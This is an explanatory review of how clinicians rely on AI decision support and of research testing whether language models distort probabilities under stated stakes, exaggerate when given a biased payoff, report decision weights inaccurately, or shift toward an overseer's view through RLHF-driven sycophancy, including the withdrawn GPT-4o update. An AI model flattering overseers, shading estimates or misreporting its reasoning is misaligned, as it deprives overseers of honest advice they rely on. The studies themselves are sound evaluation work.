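In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists placed each lesion on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", saw the AI's position on the same scale and could then change their answer. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time. Their own accuracy rose by only about one percentage point (from 63% to 65%, rounded).

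When a dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the correct answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Both figures mostly reflect the same reluctance to change an answer, rather than stubbornness in the first case and good judgment in the second. The dermatologists were slightly more likely to follow wrong advice (14%) than to accept a needed correction (10%). Their accuracy improved overall only because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

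Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, found the same combination at a higher level of reliance. In this study, 22 endoscopists watched videos of the esophagus with and without an AI that highlighted possible early cancers. Their published counts allow a direct comparison with the dermatologists:

| | Dermatologists | Endoscopists |
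|---|---|---|
| Clinician wrong without the AI, and AI right: clinician changed to the right answer | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | 86 of 240 (36%) |
| Clinician right without the AI, and AI wrong: clinician changed to the wrong answer | 82 of 569 (14%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

The endoscopists were more willing to change their minds, so they gained more from good advice and lost more from bad advice. Neither group was very good at telling good advice from bad. An institution should want to improve that ability, because simply raising or lowering trust in the AI exchanges one kind of mistake for the other.

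The difference in tasks explains part of the difference between the groups. The dermatologists saw a still image and a marker on a scale, with no indication of why the AI disagreed. The endoscopists' AI highlighted a place in the video, which they could watch again. The steadiness of the highlighting was also a clue. It had stayed on continuously for more than three seconds in about 82% of the cases where endoscopists corrected an error, but in about 38% of the cases where they changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

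More experienced clinicians relied less on the AI's advice but were not reliably better at judging it. Non-expert endoscopists accepted a needed correction 38% of the time and experts 28%. When the AI was wrong, both groups gave up a correct answer about 28% of the time, though there were only four experts and just 18 of their decisions were of this second kind. More experienced dermatologists also relied less on the AI, but they gained about as much accuracy from it as their less experienced colleagues.

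A study of autism referrals suggests that training has a stronger effect, but it provides very little evidence. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians and trainees four children's records each. For two of the four records, an AI highlighted relevant behavior and suggested a diagnosis. Participants were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, trainees got none of four decisions right, and fully trained clinicians got four of six right.

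Those ten decisions can't show how much harm the wrong advice did, because the two cases with wrong advice may have been harder. In one of them, participants were right only three times out of six without the AI's help, compared with two out of six with it. Across all the cases, participants without AI help were right 66.7% of the time, more often than those with correct advice (62.5%). The clearest warning is that confidence was about as high when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

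In a 2023 experiment, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists looking for lung cancer made many more errors when the AI was wrong. They missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI, but 20.7–33.0% when the AI wrongly reported the same images as normal, depending on how they received its results. On images with no abnormality, their false alarm rate rose from 51.4% without AI to 80.5–86.0% when the AI wrongly reported one.

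These radiologists were already raising far more false alarms than misses, as one would expect from people who think a miss is much worse. Yet an incorrect "normal" result from the AI led them to miss about ten times as many abnormalities. So an overseer who fears misses can still be too easily reassured.

Blame may help to explain this. The dermatologists answered an anonymous online survey without pay and lost nothing by rejecting the AI. In practice, a jury may judge a radiologist more harshly for wrongly dismissing an AI's warning, and slightly less harshly for missing something the AI also missed. Both effects would make clinicians agree with an AI more in practice than as survey volunteers. But none of these experiments changed who would take the blame while keeping the task the same, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

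### Confidence, explanations and extra tests

Clinical trials offer less evidence about displayed confidence than the laboratory games do. Küper and colleagues varied the AI's apparent confidence at random within a narrow range, so a dermatologist couldn't have learned anything from it. Roser and colleagues didn't show probabilities, though they recommend testing them.

Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, describe a trial in which 121 clinicians assessed remote patients for strep throat with the help of either a familiar clinical checklist or an AI. The AI's advice was always correct and improved the clinicians' predictions, but they still ordered more tests to confirm negative cases. The average testing rate was 0.30 with the checklist, 0.45 with an AI that described its performance and 0.51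 with an AI that showed which symptoms had influenced its advice.

The clinicians also trusted the AI a little less than the checklist, which probably explains some of the extra tests. A clinician who doubts a "no" can order a test, with little personal downside, and let the laboratory take responsibility. A more accurate advisor can lead to more false alarms if overseers don't feel able to rely on its negative answers.

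Describing the AI in more detail may not give them that confidence. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, gave 420 American primary care physicians either more or less information about an imaginary AI tool and found no difference in their confidence in their decisions or in how useful they thought the tool was. The type of decision mattered slightly more. Physicians considering a prescription trusted the tool less, and relied more on their own examination, than those considering a referral to a specialist. A referral is easier to defend, and it passes the next decision to the specialist. Kim and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, and only about 4% of the physicians they sampled took part.

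Almost all of these studies used *vignettes*, which are written or recorded cases with no live patient. Vignettes let researchers know the right answer, show many clinicians the same case, and avoid the problem of selective labels. But they can't show whether a clinician would act differently with a frightened family present or after being sued. Researchers also choose how often the AI is wrong, and participants usually see a few dozen cases in which every answer counts equally. Participants also don't have to respond to the same alarm dozens of times a week, as they might at work.

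### Sepsis alerts and alarm fatigue

Hospital alarms for sepsis show what happens when clinicians receive a large volume of advice. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better with early treatment, so a miss is much worse than a needless check. Many American hospitals have used a sepsis prediction model built into Epic's records software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

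At the alert threshold in the study, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so there were about seven false alarms for every real case. The model also missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Its AUROC was only 0.63, too low for any threshold to fix both the false alarms and the missed cases. Lowering the threshold would have caught more cases but flagged even more patients without sepsis, and raising it would have missed even more cases.

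*Alarm fatigue* (or alert fatigue) occurs when staff receive so many alarms that they stop giving each one proper attention. Kim and colleagues cite a review of various kinds of clinical alert, not only those for sepsis, in which physicians overrode more than 90%. An override can be correct, however. At the Michigan threshold, a doctor who responded to every real case and dismissed every false alarm would have overridden 88% of the alerts. A hospital therefore can't tell from the override rate alone whether staff are fatigued or are sensibly ignoring a poor alarm. It also has to know how many of the dismissed alerts were real.

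Alarm fatigue arises partly because alarm thresholds are set to suit one party. A manufacturer or manager may take the blame if no alarm sounds while a patient develops sepsis. False alarms take up nurses' and doctors' time and make their other patients wait. Under the formula for the action threshold, a person who isn't harmed at all by false alarms has a threshold of zero and would want an alarm for everyone. After a death, that person can also say that the system gave a warning, which shifts the blame to whoever dismissed it.

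A more sensitive alarm can leave patients less safe, even if misses are all that matters. Suppose that a sensitive alarm produces 100 alerts, 12 of them real, and that tired staff respond to a random tenth of them. They will catch about one real case. If a stricter alarm produces 30 alerts, 8 of them real, and staff respond to 80%, they will catch about six. (The response rates are invented.) The stricter alarm flags fewer real cases, but staff catch more of them. A hospital should therefore choose a threshold based on the results after staff respond, and count the time each alert takes.

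Newer systems have done better than the one in Michigan. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system and its effects on sepsis treatment timing* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports that an alarm used in five hospitals identified 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those as likely sepsis. These figures aren't strictly comparable with Michigan's, because a clinician's confirmation is not an independent diagnosis, but they suggest that staff will keep responding to an alarm that is right reasonably often.

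Another system can decline to give an answer, much like the neutral option in the model by McLaughlin and Spiess, who cite the system's early design as an example. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (2024), Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues studied the system's introduction in two San Diego emergency departments. The in-hospital death rate among sepsis patients was 1.9 percentage points lower than the researchers expected from earlier trends. A comparison over time can't rule out other improvements in care as the cause, or show how much the option of giving no answer contributed.

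## Tests of whether stakes change what language models report

A hospital can change the threshold of a sepsis alarm without changing the risk score behind it. But a language model often receives the evidence and the consequences of errors in the same prompt, and nothing in its design keeps them separate. It might report a probability of 20% instead of 10% if the prompt says that a miss would be catastrophic. This belief distortion counts the same harm twice, as the severity effect does in human readers, but it occurs before the overseer sees the number.

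### Probabilities before and after the costs appear

Yamin and colleagues ran the most direct test, in the study that supplied the earlier example of the student who might drop out. They took 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and equipment failure, and turned ten records from each into short written cases. For each case, they first asked a model five times for only the probability of the event, and averaged the answers. In a fresh conversation, they then gave the model the same evidence, told it two possible actions and how bad each error would be, and asked for both a probability and a decision.

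The experiment used five pairs of costs, which put the correct threshold at 9%, 17%, 50%, 83% or 91%, and described each pair in eight ways. In different versions, for example, the model had to pay for a protective measure, buy insurance, place a bet or compare the relative costs of the two errors. The evidence stayed the same, so the probability should have too. Running every combination twice produced 16,000 decisions for each style of prompt.

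Some change is unavoidable, because language models choose their words partly at random and may answer 10% one time and 15% the next. The researchers measured this noise by repeating identical prompts, and then removed it:

excess distortion = √(observed change² − change expected from noise²)

If the average change is 0.20 and noise alone would produce 0.08, for example, the excess is about 0.18.

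The six models, from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families, were small ones that an organization could run on its own hardware. When they answered directly, the excess distortion was between 0.16 and 0.24. A shift of that size could raise an honest estimate of 10% above the 25% threshold of the institution in the worked example. When the models were asked to reason step by step or shown a solved example, the excess distortion ranged from 0.10 to 0.27. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions in the direct answers also contradicted the probability in the same answer, as when a model reports 30% but still holds back at a threshold of 9%.

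The distortion figures don't record direction, so they can't show whether the models raised their probabilities when the consequences of a miss became worse, as the severity effect would predict, or raised them in some cases and lowered them in others. An overseer could learn to correct for consistent exaggeration, but not for erratic shifts.

Some of the shift may also come from the new wording rather than the costs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives examples that involved no costs. In one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 at 3%, but answered 10% when asked whether the death toll would reach four figures.

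Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, testing larger models on four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked the models only for a probability, either without mentioning costs or after listing the cost of a miss, a false alarm and a refusal to decide.

| Model | Typical difference between repeats of the plain prompt | Typical difference once the prompt lists costs |
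|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 |

(These are root-mean-square differences, which give extra weight to large shifts, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for the small models.)

At high reasoning effort, GPT-5's probabilities moved only slightly more when the researchers introduced costs than when they repeated the same question. Llama's moved about twice as much. Belief distortion therefore seems to be a real problem for some models but a minor one for others, so an institution would have to test the model it uses.

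### What fine-tuning repaired

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the small models, training them further on worked examples. In each example, the target probability was the model's own earlier answer, and the target action was the one that followed from that probability. They never used the true outcome, so the training could make a model more consistent but was not designed to make it more accurate.

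For models trained to answer directly, excess distortion fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. It was two to three times as high on subjects left out of the training as on subjects the training covered. Describing the stakes in an unfamiliar way added at most 0.02.

Decisions followed the opposite pattern. A new subject made little difference, but when the training had left out a whole class of descriptions, such as bets and trades, 16–43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability. Training the models to write out the calculation worked better on familiar descriptions, where three of the larger models made this mistake less than 2% of the time. But on unfamiliar classes, three models did worse after this training than they had before it, when they were only asked to reason step by step. So if an institution describes its stakes in an unusual way, a trained model could give a sound probability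 but make a decision that doesn't follow from it.

The researchers also tested whether models notice when a cost is missing. In half of the cases, they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as how many minutes the intervention takes. The model should then have named what was missing and made no decision. Before training, models that answered directly were right about whether anything was missing in only 11–43% of cases. Always answering "nothing is missing" would have scored 50%, so the models must have misjudged some of the complete cases too.

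This skill was easy to teach. After direct training, the smallest Gemma model was right 85% of the time and the others at least 93%. But models trained to look for missing costs made worse decisions when no costs were missing. Five of the six models did best when two trained copies split the work, with one checking for missing costs and the other deciding the complete cases. Together, the two copies handled 88–99% of cases correctly.

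Overseers probably often don't tell the model how bad each kind of error would be. An overseer who fears an inquiry is unlikely to type that a miss would end their career, and many institutions have never written down how much worse one error is than the other. A model that doesn't detect that this information is missing will make a decision anyway.

### Advisors with a payoff for exaggeration

In those experiments, the model had nothing to gain from reporting a higher or lower number. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave models an explicit reason to exaggerate by casting them as the biased advisor in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw the true state, a number between 0 and 1, along with the payoff rule and the size of its own bias, which ranged from 0 to 0.12. It then sent one message. The eight models sent 39,569 messages in total.

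With no bias, the models reported the truth. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of the truth plus the bias, and larger biases produced much the same pattern. (The pooled results exclude Llama 3.3 70B because about 16% of its replies broke the required format.) Prompts that stressed maximizing the payoff produced almost the same results as prompts that stressed accurate and honest communication. Asking for honesty in the instructions may therefore do little if the same instructions give the advisor a stake in the answer.

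An overseer who knows the bias can subtract it, but one who doesn't will act on the exaggerated number, which is what the advisor's payoff rewards. With a bias of 0.12, the overseer who doesn't know it loses 0.12², or about 0.014. That is still less than the average loss of 0.035 from the vague reports that Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts.

A constant addition can do more harm when the decision is whether to act at all. Suppose the number is the probability of a threat and the overseer applies the institution's 25% threshold. An advisor that adds 12 percentage points will report every belief between 13% and 25% as above the threshold. At a belief of 15%, acting loses the institution an expected 0.4 more than holding back. The overseer could discover the addition by comparing past reports with outcomes, but not where acting hides the outcome. The addition may also change when a vendor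 rewrites the model's instructions.

It's also unclear whether the models were misstating the truth or recommending an action. The truth plus the bias is the action that would suit the advisor best, and most messages were bare numbers. A message of "0.62" could mean "the state is 0.62" or "you should choose 0.62", and the overseer can't tell which.

At least some of the models could have used a vaguer strategy than this one. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models often worked out or recalled the right boundaries. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, while the four models without reasoning almost never did. (The planned analysis had missed much of this because it read "Interval 7" as the number 7.) But vagueness usually lowered the advisor's payoff in this setup, since the simulated overseer had already learned to correct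 for the simpler exaggeration. It is still unknown how these models would report if vagueness raised the advisor's payoff.

### Decisions that don't follow from the stated probability

An honest, stable probability won't explain a model's recommendation if the recommendation doesn't depend on it. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested this dependence with bets. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probabilities of events on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event 70% when the market gives it 50% should bet that it will happen.

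No model bet in the direction of its stated probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet in the opposite direction. Lack of skill doesn't explain this well, because nearly all of the models had bet sensibly on a fair coin under the same rules. A model might reasonably learn something from the market's figure, but that should make its bet smaller, not reverse it.

The models also had a search tool and instructions to use it when unsure, but they looked up answers only somewhat more often when their confidence was low. Better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent than others across the experiments (an average correlation of 0.17). So if a vendor shows that a model is well calibrated, that is little evidence that its recommendations follow from its probabilities.

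Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing how the model weighs the two errors. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% chance of a disease and recommends treating 30 of them. If the 20% reflects all the model's information about the disease, those 30 should be no more likely to have it than the other 70. If 12 of the 30 have it but only 8 of the other 70 do, the recommendations contain evidence that the probability left out.

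In all 16 combinations of four models and four diagnosis tasks, the researchers found that the model's decision contained some information about the disease that its stated probability did not. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by only about 5% on average for the stronger models, GPT-5 with high reasoning and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. An overseer who sees only a strong model's probability therefore loses little information. A model could pass this test and still be dishonest if it misreported its beliefs and acted consistently with the false reports.

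Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found models that kept their reported probabilities steady when the stakes changed but also failed to adjust their decisions. Each model could answer an exam question or decline. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and declining scored 0, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was at least λ/(1 + λ). When λ was 10, this threshold was about 91%.

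As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models' stated confidence hardly changed, which is what an overseer should want. But the models also kept answering almost every question, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference. The researchers then ignored the models' choices and applied the threshold to the stated confidence themselves. On the hardest exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score (scaled for the size of the penalty) from −0.54 to −0.09, even though its confidence was badly calibrated.

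### The cost ratio behind a recommendation

A person or language model that recommends an action has in effect weighed the two errors against each other, even if nobody told the model how. In their study of emergency triage, Yamin and colleagues inferred these weights from the models' behavior. For each written case, they asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, whether the patient should go to the emergency department.

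Suppose a model sends about a fifth of the patients it puts at 10%, half of those at 20% and nearly all of those at 40%. Its decisions are evenly split at 20%, so that is its apparent threshold, and the implied cost ratio is (1 − 0.2)/0.2, or 4. To use all of the cases at once, the researchers fitted a curve of a standard kind from economics. With two actions, it can be written as

chance of referral = 1 / (1 + e^−D), where D = p × c_miss − (1 − p) × c_FA

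D is the expected cost of holding back minus the expected cost of acting. At the threshold, D is zero and the chance of referral is 50%. If both costs double, the referral curve gets steeper but crosses 50% at the same place, so the method recovers only the ratio of the two costs. For most models and prompts, the recovered threshold correctly described 80–100% of the decisions.

ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, behaving as if needless visits were a serious harm. The other model families in the comparison caught 94–100% of the same emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%, without any instructions about how bad each error was. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms. A lower threshold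 alone would normally bring more false alarms, so stating the relative harms seems to have also made the model's decisions follow its probabilities more closely.

This is good evidence about GPT-5-mini but weaker evidence about ChatGPT Health, which the researchers couldn't reproduce because its configuration is secret and the version in the original test was no longer available. Still, GPT-5-mini's decisions resembled the published ones more than any other model's did.

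The set of clear emergencies was also small, at 64 of 576 cases. These seem to come from only four underlying cases, because each written case came in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. A single unusual underlying case could therefore change the result a great deal. Under a wider definition, 640 of 1,248 cases were emergencies, and the models still ranked these well, with AUROC scores of 0.88–0.94 at high reasoning.

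However, most of the models were poorly calibrated, which affects what a recovered ratio means. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 20% chance of needing emergency care, but 60% of them need it. If the model starts referring patients at 20%, it looks cautious, with a ratio of 4. But the true probability at that threshold is 60%, which implies a ratio of about 0.7 and means that the model treats a needless visit as worse than a missed emergency. Good ranking and poor calibration also occur together outside medicine. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that every model tested was overconfident about its own success at tasks, though most could predict better than chance which tasks they would complete.

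Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could use a poorly calibrated model by having its clinicians review a sample of local cases and state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The hospital would then choose the cutoff on the model's own scale that gives the lowest weighted total of errors. It would need to recheck the cutoff from time to time, because the cutoff works only while the model's numbers keep the same relation to patient outcomes.

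Telling the model the desired ratio is less dependable. The researchers tried seven ratios, from a needless visit being 100 times as bad as a miss to the reverse. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the instruction closely over most of that range. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted to the ratio when reasoning was off or at its lowest setting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes.

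Asking a model what ratio it uses is even less reliable. In the revealed-preference study, Yamin and colleagues compared four models' accounts of their ratios with their decisions. The ratio that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reported for a task matched only 24% of its decisions, while the ratio inferred from its behavior matched 82%. With high reasoning, the figures were 58% and 75%. All four models tended to exaggerate how heavily they weighed a miss, so a model would probably assure an overseer that it was being careful whether or not it was.

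Supplying a probability in the prompt also changed how the models appeared to weigh their options. Some models nearly always declined to make a diagnosis without one but made many more diagnoses when given one, as if the penalty for declining had risen. Changing what a model is told about the evidence can therefore change its apparent values, just as changing the stakes can change its probabilities. Wang and colleagues applied the threshold outside the model, which avoids relying on the model to keep its probabilities separate from its values when it makes a decision.

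In the triage study, the default ratio varied widely between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. Suppose two models both give a patient a 15% chance of needing emergency care. One behaves as if a miss is twice as bad as a needless visit, so its threshold is 33% and it recommends staying at home. The other behaves as if a miss is ten times as bad, so its threshold is 9% and it recommends going in. A doctor who sees only "stay at home" can't tell whether the model gave an emergency a low probability or gave needless visits a lot of weight. The hospital could reverse the advice by changing vendors or turning down the reasoning to save money, without anyone deciding to change how much misses matter.

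A recommendation given without a probability therefore hides how the model weighs one kind of error against the other, a weighting that nobody chose. An overseer who fears an inquiry could also quietly choose a weighting by picking a model whose default threshold is close to their own 5% and then citing its recommendations as neutral advice. Reporting the probability beside the institution's own threshold is the honest alternative to shading, and it would also expose the overseer's choice.

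## Tests of whether language models shift toward the overseer's view

An overseer who tells a model how bad a miss would be often also reveals what they already believe. Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance that a threat is real when asked neutrally, but 40% when the overseer adds "I'm fairly sure this one is real". The model may be treating the overseer's judgment as evidence, which can be reasonable, or it may have learned in training that agreement gets good ratings.

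### How training on approval can teach agreement

Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People pick the answer they prefer from each pair. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices and uses those predictions to score new answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and the language model can learn to agree more often.

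Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it. A user's tentative wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27%, and when users questioned correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. The researchers also analyzed 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's training data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

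The reward model used for Claude 2 had a similar weakness. When users stated a common misconception, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with them above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The effect of optimizing for these scores was less clear. Some kinds of sycophancy grew during reinforcement learning, but picking the highest-scoring of many answers reduced others. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so approval is probably one of several causes.

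A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes a model in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The answer's reward is r, and β is how strongly training favors high rewards. If every answer that agrees with a false belief gets a reward δ higher than every answer that corrects it, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βδ). In an invented example where βδ is 1, a language model that agreed 30% of the time before training will agree about 54% of the time afterward, but one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 2.7%. The shift is therefore largest where the language model was uncertain before training, which is also where an overseer most needs an independent opinion.

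*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied question-answering and programming tasks in which evaluators can miss mistakes. Training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when their answers were wrong. A comparison model, rewarded only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test, became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. In question answering, this was because its explanations weren't very convincing.

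The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The usual evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. Asking users whether they liked the update was unlikely to reveal the problem, just as trust ratings in the icy-road game favored the worst warning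 system.

Later evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreeable answers is weaker, and more dependent on the setting, than this history implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people compared answers. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable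 one.

Some developers now use an AI judge with written criteria in place of human raters, which can introduce a similar bias. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on criteria for 20 values they expected to encourage sycophancy. It agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test questions, compared with 36.9% after training on criteria that favored the opposite values. Criteria for randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others, so the problem seems to come from how developers define particular values.

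### When the overseer's opinion is evidence

A fair test can't count every shift toward the overseer's view as sycophancy, because the overseer's opinion can be evidence the advisor should use. A commander may have seen reports that the advisor hasn't, and an experienced nurse's worry may predict trouble better than the patient's chart does.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the justified movement. The advisor should multiply the odds it had before hearing the opinion by this ratio:

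how often the overseer suspects real threats / how often the overseer suspects harmless ones

Suppose the advisor initially puts the probability of a real threat at 10%, which is odds of 1/9. Past records show that the overseer suspects 60% of real threats and 30% of harmless cases. The overseer's suspicion therefore doubles the odds to 2/9, and the advisor should report about 18%. If it reports 40% instead, it has multiplied the odds by 6, which would be right only if the overseer were six times as likely to suspect a real threat as a harmless case. An institution that acts when the probability exceeds 25% would act on the 40% report but not on the 18% one.

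Suppose the overseer fears an inquiry and suspects almost everything, including 95% of real threats and 90% of harmless cases. The ratio of these rates is about 1.06, so the advisor should report a 10.5% chance of a threat, however forcefully the overseer expresses the suspicion. An opinion also deserves little weight if it is based on a file the advisor has already read, just as a radiologist shouldn't count the AI's reading of the same X-ray as separate evidence.

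Few institutions keep records that would reveal this ratio for each overseer. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the excess without it.

### Separating evidence from deference

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask a model for the same probability in three ways. One prompt gives no opinion, another says that a named person believes the outcome will occur, and the third replaces that person with "I". A stranger's belief and the user's belief should be about equally informative, so the researchers count any extra movement for the user as sycophancy. They measure it in log-odds:

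shift = log(odds when the user believes it) − log(odds when a third party believes it)

If a model reported 18% after hearing a colleague's opinion and 40% after hearing the same opinion from the overseer, the shift in log odds would be log 3, or about 1.1.

The models predicted how conversations would end, judged whether actions were moral and judged whether they were culturally acceptable. All six models in the main comparison moved further for the user than for a third party. The average extra shift was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.08 for GPT-4o mini and 0.62 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A shift of 0.07 raises 10% to 10.6%, and a shift of 0.62 raises it to about 17%. These figures are rough. The smallest Llama model shifted by 1.16, enough to turn 10% into 26%, but by only 0.35 when the researchers asked each question five times.

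The third-party comparison is an imperfect baseline. When a prompt mentions only one person's opinion, the model may infer that the user shares it, and the method then misses some sycophancy. In real work, the overseer may also know more than a stranger, which would justify some extra shift toward the overseer's view.

As a second check, Atwell and colleagues asked each model for its starting probability and for how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true or false, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what the final probability should have been. The models were often far from it even when nobody had expressed an opinion, with typical errors of about 0.2 to 0.45. Agreeing with the user generally increased the error if a model had already moved too far from its starting probability. If a model had moved too little, agreeing usually brought it closer to the correct probability, though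 for the wrong reason. An overseer who sees only the final probability can't tell these cases apart.

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) avoids the need for a baseline by giving a model the same question with opposite nudges, such as "I think it's A" and "I think it's not A", and comparing how often the model chooses A. Five of the six models agreed more with a position when nudged toward it on all three sets of questions, and more certain wording generally had a larger effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly favored the opposite of the user's view on contested debate questions, which is also a distortion because the user's opinion still changes the answer.

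Most advisors write sentences as well as numbers, and a phrase such as "there is still some concern" can favor an overseer's view without endorsing it. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) presents a measure of the same name that covers this kind of language. The researchers wrote 32 prompts about each of 349 factual claims, with the user sounding anything from skeptical to convinced. Other AI models then read each prompt and each answer and estimated how much its writer would pay for a bet that wins $1 if the claim is true. The score is the slope of the answer's log-odds against the user's log-odds, multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means the answer moves about a fifth as far as the user's apparent belief.

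Botas and colleagues wanted to exclude justified shifts from the score, so they chose questions on which a user was unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and discarded prompts that contained new evidence. They scored ordinary questions separately from instructions to carry out a task. The table shows results from August 2026 for some leading models. The last two columns apply the scores to a hypothetical case in which the model gives a neutral overseer a probability of 10%, and the overseer then sounds 90% sure.

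| Model | Score in conversation | Score under instruction | 10% becomes, in conversation | 10% becomes, under instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 | 10% | 14% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 | 11% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 | 11% | 14% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 | 13% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 | 14% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 | 17% | 34% |

None of these models would take the overseer past the institution's 25% threshold in conversation, but two would under instruction. This matters because an overseer who already wants to act may ask for a memo explaining why action is necessary, rather than ask how likely the threat is. Botas and colleagues give the example of a doctor who writes that a patient's symptoms "clearly indicate no serious risk" and asks for a report supporting discharge. They counted only instructions where the truth clearly mattered, so harmless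 requests such as debate practice don't explain the higher scores. The ranking of the models was stable across AI judges, but one judge gave instruction scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other.

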